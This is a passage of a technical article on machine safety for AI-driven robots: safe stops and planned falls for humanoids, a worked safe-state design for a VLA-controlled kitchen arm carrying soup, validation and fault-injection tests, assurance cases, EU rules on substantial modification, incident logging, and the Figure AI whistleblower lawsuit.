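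The paper gives a worst case of about 1.1 s, which matches the sum only if the message takes 39 ms. Using the full 192 ms limit gives 1.27 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.0 m in that time, more than the cell's shorter side. Most of the delay comes from the robot's own stop, so a faster light curtain would hardly shorten it.

Stopping a walking robot faster could increase the danger, because braking too hard can tip it over. If the stop request arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to place that foot before it can stand still. The separation distance therefore has to allow for the phase of a step from which stopping takes longest.

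The researchers also interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced stand within 0.5 to 1.3 s. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence. They left the rate of false stops and the full curve of stopping distance against speed to a later study.

They tentatively compare the halt to a Category 1 stop. But if the robot stays powered to keep standing, the halt is closer to Category 2. It would fit Category 1 if the robot moved into a posture that needs no power and then switched off its drives.

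### What can replace cutting the power

A **controlled stand** is the simplest replacement, and the communication trials are direct evidence that it can work. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that without one, a communication problem made the company's humanoid, Digit, fall when its safety controller was outside the robot. Agility later added an onboard safety controller and a Category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the controller provides safety functions at PL d. Such a controller can reliably trigger the stop, but the robot still needs its balancing software to stop without falling.

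A balancing robot can also stay standing only while its battery, sensors and computer keep working. Lowering the robot reduces this dependence. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a new Agility humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. If the kneeling posture is stable without power, the drives can switch off. The maker still has to keep people's feet and hands out of the space the robot descends into.

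A **fallback controller** is a separate program that takes over from the task program and moves the robot to a chosen posture. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used one to return a G1 humanoid to an upright stance with its arms in a default position. The controller had no information about the robot's surroundings. In simulation, most unsafe stops occurred because the upper body hit something while the legs stood still, so a fallback posture that is safe in an empty room may be unsafe beside a conveyor.

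To deal with this, they trained a monitor that predicts whether a safe stop is still possible, so that the robot can stop before it is too late. They replayed recorded states in simulation, triggered the fallback controller and labelled each outcome. On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unsafe states but would have raised false alarms in 30.0% of safe ones. In a separate simulated test, higher floor friction reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%.

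Sun and colleagues argue that more than 99% accuracy on unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, but accuracy alone cannot show that, as with obstacle detection on railways. The setting that reached 99.38% on unsafe states recognised only 62% of safe ones. Three of these researchers later wrote in the Siemens study that such a monitor does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned stopping program with two estimators. One predicts the chance of a successful stop, and the other estimates how close the robot is to falling. The robot tries to stand only if both give favourable readings five times in a row. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, which resists movement while the robot goes down.

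The stopping program succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 simulated states taken from unfamiliar human movements. At one stop an hour, the 3.6% failure rate would mean a fall about every 28 hours, which is 36,000 times the maximum failure rate for PL d. Ordinary work would probably include fewer difficult poses and so fewer falls, but the gap is very large.

In a separate test on familiar motions, the estimators approved 31 of 797 stops that ended in a fall, or 3.9%. They also rejected 9.7% of the stops that would have succeeded, which would have made the robot go down unnecessarily. On unfamiliar motions, one version of the combined check approved 2.8% of failures and another approved 18.5%.

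On a real G1, the researchers triggered stops near the riskiest moment of each of five recorded motions. Stops failed 5 times in 90 attempts during the three easiest motions and 28 times in 30 during the hardest. For the remaining motion, the paper gives conflicting results of 1 failure in 30 and a 50% failure rate. The researchers did not record the robot's pose. They inferred falls from the estimators' own readings, so these trials are weak evidence that the estimators were right.

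A **planned fall** is the last resort. Damping may soften the fall, but Long and colleagues did not design it to protect bystanders. Prather and Keller suggest that the robot fall away from people, and give the example of a protected zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for its speed and direction. They also mention airbags, soft surfaces and overhead gantries. A gantry that can hold the robot's weight makes cutting the power safe again, but only for a robot that works in one small area.

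### Standards for robots that balance

The study group concluded that PL and SIL alone are poorly suited to assessing balance, because a fall depends on what the robot is doing and on its surroundings as well as on failed parts. It recommended a shared classification of robots and two phases of work on stability. ASTM and IEEE would first develop measures and tests, such as pushing a robot while it stands, walks or carries a load. ISO and IEC would then turn the results into minimum safety thresholds. This order is sensible, though the hardware that keeps the robot standing will still need failure rates.

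ISO has begun work on a standard, ISO 25785-1, without waiting for those tests. It will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. It will be a type-C standard, according to Tech Briefs. According to ISO's project proposal, ISO 3691-4, on driverless trucks, excludes these robots, and ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of mobility. ISO 25785-2 is to cover the integration of finished applications.

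By June 2026, the text had reached consultation as a committee draft at ISO. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a parallel European project.

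The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover a humanoid in the care-home kitchen. It also excludes hazards from dangerous loads such as acids. For the kitchen, ISO 13482 requires makers to minimise overturning and falling, but Prather and Keller point out that the standard refers to wheelchair tests, which do not address a robot that steps to keep its balance. China is planning its own mandatory standards. Xinhua (2026) reports in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the industry ministry is consulting until 9 December on projects that include the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids.

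### A safe state for an arm carrying hot soup

The example arm cannot fall over, but it can spill. Suppose it carries two litres of soup in an open pan 20 cm wide and 11 cm deep, so the surface is 4.6 cm below the rim. When the pan slows down, the soup rises at the front wall by about

rise = r · a / g

where r is the pan's radius, a the deceleration and g the acceleration due to gravity. Sloshing can briefly double the rise. The arm's normal stop from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 s gives 3.4 cm, or up to 6.8 cm with sloshing, so the soup may spill over the rim. At 0.5 m/s² the figure is at most about 1 cm.

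The maker could therefore specify the safe state like this:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Applies when | Temperature sensor at the gripper reads above 50 °C or gives no valid reading |
| Before lifting | Nobody within 3.6 m, no more than two litres by weight, and a clear heatproof strip under the whole path |
| While carrying | Pan level, at most 5 cm above the strip, and moving at no more than 0.25 m/s |
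| Triggers | Person within 3.6 m, emergency stop, missing action chunk or lost communication |
| Time limit | Drive power off within 2.0 s of the trigger |
| Final state | Pan on the strip, gripper and brakes closed, drives without power |
| Restart | Care worker checks the pan and resets the arm, which discards the old action chunk |

A conventional program carries out the sequence, without using the VLA:

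- at 0 s a trigger occurs, and the safety controller blocks further commands from the VLA;
- at 0.1 s the arm starts to brake at 0.5 m/s²;
- at 0.6 s the pan stops moving sideways, about 9 cm from where it was at the trigger;
- by 1.3 s the arm has lowered the pan onto the strip;
- by 1.5 s the wrist sensor has confirmed that the strip carries the weight, and the drives switch off;
- at 2.0 s a separate timer cuts the power if it is still on.

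The 3.6 m comes from the separation formula, using the 2.0 s limit. A person can walk 3.2 m in that time, and the arm's travel and the earlier allowances add 0.39 m. Few kitchens have that much room, so the maker will probably need a fixed screen in front of the path or a locking lid on the pan. The maker can then recalculate the distance for the access or spill risk that remains.

The specification also needs exceptions. If the wrist sensor detects resistance before the pan reaches the strip, there may be a hand underneath, so the arm raises the pan, applies its brakes and calls staff. If the arm has trapped someone, it stops pushing and keeps the pan level while staff use the manual release. If the arm is pouring, it first turns the vessel upright. In a power failure the arm cannot lower the pan, but the spring-loaded brakes and gripper hold the pan no more than 5 cm above the strip.

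The first assessor estimated that the scald risk required PL d. The maker can calculate a PFHd for the sensors, timer, safety controller and brakes, but lowering the pan gently also depends on the motion controller. Without a failure rate for that controller, the maker can claim PL d in the file for cutting the power within 2.0 s, but not for setting the pan down.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing a robot's authorisation at random points and comparing its behaviour with the approved exit. The maker of this arm can use cold coloured water, trigger stops throughout the carry and the pour, and record how much spills and how long the power takes to go off. The tests should include a sudden power cut at 0.25 m/s, because the brakes then stop the pan much more abruptly than the planned sequence does.

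## Validating the analysis, keeping it valid and reviewing someone else's

Validation means checking the installed machine against the analysis. It is needed because the PFHd calculated for the example arm's protective stop can be correct even if an electrician has wired the scanner to the wrong input. For a robot driven by a learned model, the check has to be repeatable, because the model will change several times during the machine's life.

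### Inspection, measurement and fault injection

ISO 13849-2 covers validating the safety-related parts of control systems. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 contains the general procedure, but the lists of faults to consider are still in ISO 13849-2. The people who validate a safety function should be independent of its design, although they may work for the same company. They write a plan first, so that nobody chooses the pass criteria after seeing the results.

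Inspection comes first because it is cheap. The validator compares the wiring, part numbers, software versions and safety settings with the design documents.

The next step is measurement. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-1 requires stopping data at 33%, 66% and 100% of speed, payload and extension for robots without a function that limits stopping time or distance. Combining these values gives 27 cases, and an integrator can use the same grid for any arm. Where a task relies on force limiting, the integrator must also measure contact force and pressure. The annex describing how to measure them and the table in Part 2 that matches each requirement to a way of verifying it are both informative, so the integrator may choose another method but can't omit the check.

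In fault injection, the validator causes faults on purpose. A category 3 stop must still work after any single fault, and where reasonably practicable it must detect the fault by the next demand. On the example arm, the validator might unplug one of the scanner's two output wires, hold a relay contact closed or freeze an encoder reading. After each fault the validator triggers the stop, checks that the arm still halts, and then tries to restart it.

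Designers may exclude some faults from the list if they give a reason. For example, they can rule out a short circuit between two wires that run in separate protected cables. Exclusions without a reason are worth checking in a review, because an excluded fault is left out of both the calculation and the tests.

### Replacing the model with worst-case commands

If a stop works 500 times while the VLA is driving, it has been tested only against the motions the VLA produced. The claim in the file is that the stop works whatever the model commands. To test that claim, the validator disconnects the model and sends action chunks from a script instead.

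Most of the script comes from the classes in the interface analysis (too fast, too far, too late, frozen, oscillating). The script should also send malformed chunks and keep sending commands after a stop. Random numbers are a poor substitute because 350 of them mostly cancel out and make the arm tremble in place. The worst commands are coordinated so that every joint accelerates the tool in the same direction.

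One such command shows how much the separation distance of 1.19 m depends on the tool never exceeding 1.0 m/s. Suppose the drives can accelerate the tool at 5 m/s², and the script commands full acceleration towards a dummy just as the dummy enters the scanner's field. During the 0.1 s before braking starts, the tool speeds up from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s and travels 0.125 m. At the same deceleration as before, it then needs 0.45 s and 0.34 m to stop. A person walks 0.88 m in the whole 0.55 s, so with the same 0.30 m of allowances the required distance is

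0.88 + 0.125 + 0.34 + 0.30 ≈ 1.64 m

This might not show up in a year of normal work if the model is well trained. The maker can enlarge the field, limit acceleration in the drives or set the speed monitor to trip at a lower speed.

### Trials that count demands

The other kind of test is run with the model reconnected and estimates how often the model places demands on the safety functions. The arm works through scenes drawn from the file's limits of use, and the validator counts the stops caused by the model, excluding those caused by a person approaching the arm.

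If the motion controller clips excessive speeds, some demands will be missing from the count, so the log has to record each chunk before any clipping. The validator should also break the results down by scene, because twelve demands in 300 hours could be a steady rate of one every 25 hours or could include eleven that involve the same glass jug.

Counting the robot's stops misses dangerous commands that no safety function detects, such as one that makes it deliver bleach smoothly. Somebody has to watch those scenes or check what ended up on the tray.

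If the rate assumed in the file is one dangerous command per 100 hours of movement, supporting it takes about 300 hours of movement without a dangerous command, by the same arithmetic as for a failure rate. The kitchen arm would take ten years to move for that long in normal use, but a test rig running day and night would take 12 or 13 days.

| Test of the example arm | Set-up | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
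| 1. Inspection | Compare wiring, parts and safety settings with the file | No unexplained difference, and the settings' checksum matches |
| 2. Stopping | 27 combinations of speed, payload and extension, ten stops each | Standstill within 0.4 s and 0.25 m every time |
| 3. Worst-case commands | Script replaces the VLA while a dummy enters the field | Distance calculated from the worst measured stop is no larger than the installed one |
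| 4. Contact | Arm presses a measuring device at the flap position | At most 140 N and 190 N/cm² for a clamped hand |
| 5. Fault injection | One fault at a time in scanner wiring, relays, encoders and power | Arm still stops, and does not restart with a detected fault |
| 6. Interlock | Script commands motion while the chemicals cupboard is open | Drives stay without power |
| 7. Demand trial | VLA runs 300 hours of movement in representative scenes | No dangerous command from the model |
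| 8. Semantic scenes | VLA gets reworded, ambiguous and dangerous requests, with harmless stand-ins | No chemical, blade or hot item reaches the dummy |

Tests 1 to 6 support the graded functions. Tests 7 and 8 provide evidence about residual risk but don't support a performance level. They are run on the complete robot because, as Zheng and colleagues explain, a model's strong benchmark results don't establish that the whole system behaves correctly or fails safely in unfamiliar conditions.

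### From test results to an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects claims to evidence. It is needed because eight test reports and a hazard list don't by themselves show that the arm is safe enough. When the claims concern safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), as a tree of boxes for goals, strategies, context and evidence.

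Part of the tree for the packing bench might read:

- **Goal:** the arm is stationary before an approaching packer can reach it.
- **Context:** two trained adults work at the bench, and they walk.
- **Strategy:** show that the separation distance covers the travel of both arm and packer for any command from the VLA.
- **Sub-goals:** the scanner detects the packer at the set distance; the arm stops in time; dangerous failures stay below 10⁻⁶ per hour; nobody can change the settings unnoticed.
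- **Evidence:** tests 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the PFHd calculation.

This layout lets a reviewer challenge one link at a time. A defeater is a reason why evidence may fail to support its claim. If the validator had measured stops only with the VLA's own commands, that would be a defeater for "any command", however many stops the report listed.

### Patterns from a driving model

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable safety argument templates for vehicles that take natural-language instructions. The templates address two goals. The system should reject dangerous instructions, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it, and it should accept safe ones.

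Yu and colleagues start with HARA, the car industry's hazard analysis and risk assessment, which rates how severe, likely and controllable each hazardous event is. They pair each of the system's functions with each of nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing or waiting at an intersection, and ask what a dangerous instruction would lead to. Ordinary HARA covers only hazards, but they also add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the system follows a safe instruction in the same situation. Each situation becomes a sub-goal in the argument, and the analyst looks for evidence to support it.

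The study applies the method to SimLingo, a driving VLA that uses only a camera and runs in the CARLA simulator. It demonstrates how to construct the argument but doesn't measure how often SimLingo rejects a dangerous instruction, so it can't show that the model is safe.

Pairing rejection with acceptance would also work well for a robot arm. A robot that refuses everything passes any test of rejection, but refusal can hurt someone. If the arm is holding a hot pan and a care worker types "put it down", the safe response is to obey. Yu and colleagues justify acceptance for the car mainly by the need to reach the destination, so a robot analyst should add cases where refusal causes harm.

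An analyst would have to replace the nine driving situations with kitchen ones: reaching, carrying, pouring, handing over, pressing and waiting. They would also have to label each instruction as safe or dangerous in its context, which is harder in a kitchen with unmarked bottles. Where a locked cupboard can prevent the harm, the rejection goal should point to test 6 before test 8. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions to future work.

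### Keeping the case current

An assurance case describes the machine as it was at sign-off. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that engineers maintain safety cases largely by hand, at high cost and with many errors, and tend to overestimate how much a change affects.

The proposal attaches machine-readable labels to the claims. A label can identify the assumption a claim depends on and the monitor that checks it in operation. If the monitor detects a violation, software marks the claim as reopened and links the log. Other claims have a confidence score and are reopened when it drops below a threshold such as 0.95. After an update, an impact analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. An estimate of the cost of new evidence helps engineers decide what to redo first.

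For the example arm, the claim that a new image affects the motion within 1.2 s depends on inference taking 0.2 s. A timer could monitor the inference time, and the claim would need to be reviewed again if even one chunk were late.

So far Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design stage. Their software regenerates part of the argument for a nuclear inspection robot when one verification tool's results change, but engineers link a second tool's results by hand. The monitors and the impact analysis have been designed but not built. For a robot arm, the assumption monitors look more useful than the confidence scores, because a timer reading has a clear meaning and there is no agreed way to calculate 0.95 confidence that the arm won't serve bleach.

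### What each change reopens

Even without special software, the maker can decide in advance which parts of the file a change affects.

| Change | Reopens | Normally stands |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, same objects and tasks | Training FMEA, vision and wording tests, tests 7 and 8, catch rate of any semantic check | Limits of use, required levels, PFHd, tests 2 to 6 |
| New model version or type | All of the above, plus the control structure, chunk timing and typical failure signs | Required levels, PFHd, tests 2 to 6 |
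| New gripper or tool | Contact, payload, stopping, behaviour on power loss, and the model's evidence | Scanner and safety controller data |
| New object, such as a kettle | Limits of use, object properties, semantic hazards, STPA, perhaps a new safety function | Tests of existing functions, if weight and size stay within the limits |
| New place or new users | Choice of standard, limits, every risk estimate, separation distance | Component data |

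The first row shows that keeping graded functions outside the model reduces the retesting needed after an update. Retraining makes the old evidence about the model's behaviour unreliable, but the stopping, contact and fault tests did not involve the model's weights, because a script supplied the commands. After fine-tuning, the maker confirms that the checksum of the safety settings is unchanged and repeats two of the eight tests. If a learned detector could cancel the stop, the maker would also have to revalidate the stop after the same update.

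Part of the hardware calculation depends on the model, because relays and contactors wear out with switching and ISO 13849-1 derives their failure rate from how often they switch. For example, if 10% of contactors of a given type fail dangerously within 1.3 million operations, a contactor that makes 3.6 stops an hour around the clock reaches that number in 41 years. If a new model causes ten times as many stops, it gets there in about four. A demand trial after each update will show whether the stop rate used in the calculation still holds.

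Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the description of a learned component's interface as a versioned document and updating it when the model, its training data or its conditions of use change. For the arm, this could be a page for each release listing the tested light range, camera position, image age and objects. Without this page, nobody can tell which tests apply to a release.

### When a change makes a new manufacturer

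Under the EU Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change made after sale counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and dealing with that risk requires certain protective measures. These are either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment.

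If the care home hires a firm to fine-tune the arm to carry pans of soup, the firm probably becomes a manufacturer. The maker never planned for this use, scalding is a new hazard, and the arm needs a temperature sensor connected to the safety controller. Fine-tuning the arm only to recognise the home's new mugs probably would not make the firm a manufacturer.

Read literally, the definition fits semantic hazards badly. A change that lets the arm serve drinks from unlabelled bottles creates a serious hazard, but it may not meet the last condition if no protective device exists for that hazard. The change could then fall outside the definition even though it may be more dangerous than the soup example. The risk assessment has to be redone whether or not the change meets the definition.

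A maker planning to release new weights can describe the updates in the original file, including the permitted objects and the tests each release must pass. A vague reference to "future improvements" would be weak evidence that the maker had planned a particular change. For high-risk systems, the AI Act separately defines "substantial modification" by whether a change affects compliance with that Act or alters the intended purpose, so an update may qualify under one law but not the other.

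### Records that expose a wrong assumption

For a robot driven by a learned model, near misses are more useful to log than injuries, because there are more of them and each one tests an assumption in the hazard analysis. Many companies log little besides injuries.

For every stop and every reported near miss, the arm should save the instruction, the image the model used and its age, the action chunk as the model produced it, the measured joint motion, the version of the weights and settings, and any safety function that acted. A few seconds of video before and after the event are usually enough, which also limits how much footage of residents the home has to protect.

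| Assumption in the file | Record | What reopens the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Arm makes about ten trips a day | Start time of each trip | Trips regularly less than 15 minutes apart: exposure becomes F2 |
| Arm stops within 0.4 s | Time from scanner signal to standstill | A rising trend, even below 0.4 s |
| Model needs 0.2 s per chunk | Age of the image when each chunk starts | Any chunk that starts late |
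| One dangerous command in 100 hours | Unclipped chunks before each stop | A second one within a few dozen hours |
| Staff keep the chemicals cupboard shut | Blocked starts | Many in one week, since somebody may soon bypass the switch |
| Safety functions cover 90% of dangerous commands | Staff reports of near misses | Reports for which the arm logged no stop |

The last row deserves the most attention. If a care worker reports that the arm nearly scalded someone and the log records a stop, the protection worked. If the log records nothing unusual, the danger lay outside what the safety functions measure. Only people can report these events, so the home needs a form that takes a minute to fill in and a manager who doesn't blame the person who files it. If six months pass with no reports, it is more likely that nobody is reporting than that nothing has happened.

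### A reviewer's list of faults

A reviewer rarely has time to repeat the analysis. But Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 now requires the handbook to give each safety function's PL or SIL, inputs, outputs and response time. By comparing that list with the wiring diagram and the hazard list, a reviewer can find most of the following faults.

| Fault | How it shows | What to request |
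|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a part presented as one for the robot | Certificate names a scanner, controller or camera, while the brochure says "certified robot" | Certificate's exact scope, and the PFHd sum for the whole function |
| PL claimed for a function with a learned part | A network sits between sensor and stop, but the sum has no row for it | Proof that the stop works with the network switched off |
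| Average success rate offered as safety evidence | A percentage without scenes, harms or model version | Results by scene, and what happened in the failures |
| Shared sensors | The same camera, computer or calibration file appears in both the control and safety paths | Fault injection on the shared part |
| Missing semantic hazards | Hazard list contains only collisions, crushing and electricity | The rows for poison, heat, blades and allergies |
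| Outdated evidence | Version in the test report differs from the one installed | Impact analysis for each update since |
| Risk letters without reasons | "S2, F1, P2" and nothing else | The trip counts and reaction times behind each letter |
| Stop tested only with the model's own motions | Test report describes normal tasks | Test 3, with its script |

Success rates, including the LIBERO scores, measure completed tasks and not injuries. They are still the most tempting of these to accept because they are real measurements. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, announced in September that its latest VLA had completed 237 of 420 household trials in 30 homes where it had not trained. That 56% is useful to somebody wondering whether the robot can do chores, but the homes averaged 14 trials each, so nearly every trial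 in one home could have failed without changing the overall rate much.

### The dispute at Figure AI

Figure AI also faces a lawsuit about the kind of records a reviewer would want. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He alleges that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

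In *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Landymore reports Gruendel's complaint that the Figure 02 robot's blows in impact tests were twenty times above the pain threshold. Gruendel estimated that they had more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. A malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a steel refrigerator door, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash and narrowly missing an employee. The complaint also alleges that the chief engineer removed a safety feature because he disliked how it looked, and cut back a safety roadmap that investors had seen.

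DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that the company allegedly had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses and had discontinued safety certification work. A blog post on the filing, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), also lists an allegation that the robots could not reliably sense people nearby.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. According to the complaint, the official reason was instead a change in business direction, and Gruendel had received a favourable review a few weeks earlier. As of early December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that no court had tested any of the claims at trial.

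A verdict may not settle whether the robot was dangerous, because Gruendel could win without proving that it was unsafe, and Figure could win by proving another reason for the dismissal. DDG explains that California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, and that it presumes retaliation when a dismissal follows within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, unless the employer rebuts that presumption.

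The skull figure is also not conclusive by itself, because many industrial robots can fracture a skull and factories use them behind fences. A reviewer would need the speed, payload and contact area in the impact tests, and would then look for the safeguards meant to keep that force away from people. The other allegations would be quicker to check in a well-kept file, which would contain an incident log with an entry for the refrigerator, a current certificate for the emergency stop, and a signed change record, with a new risk estimate, for the removal of the safety feature.
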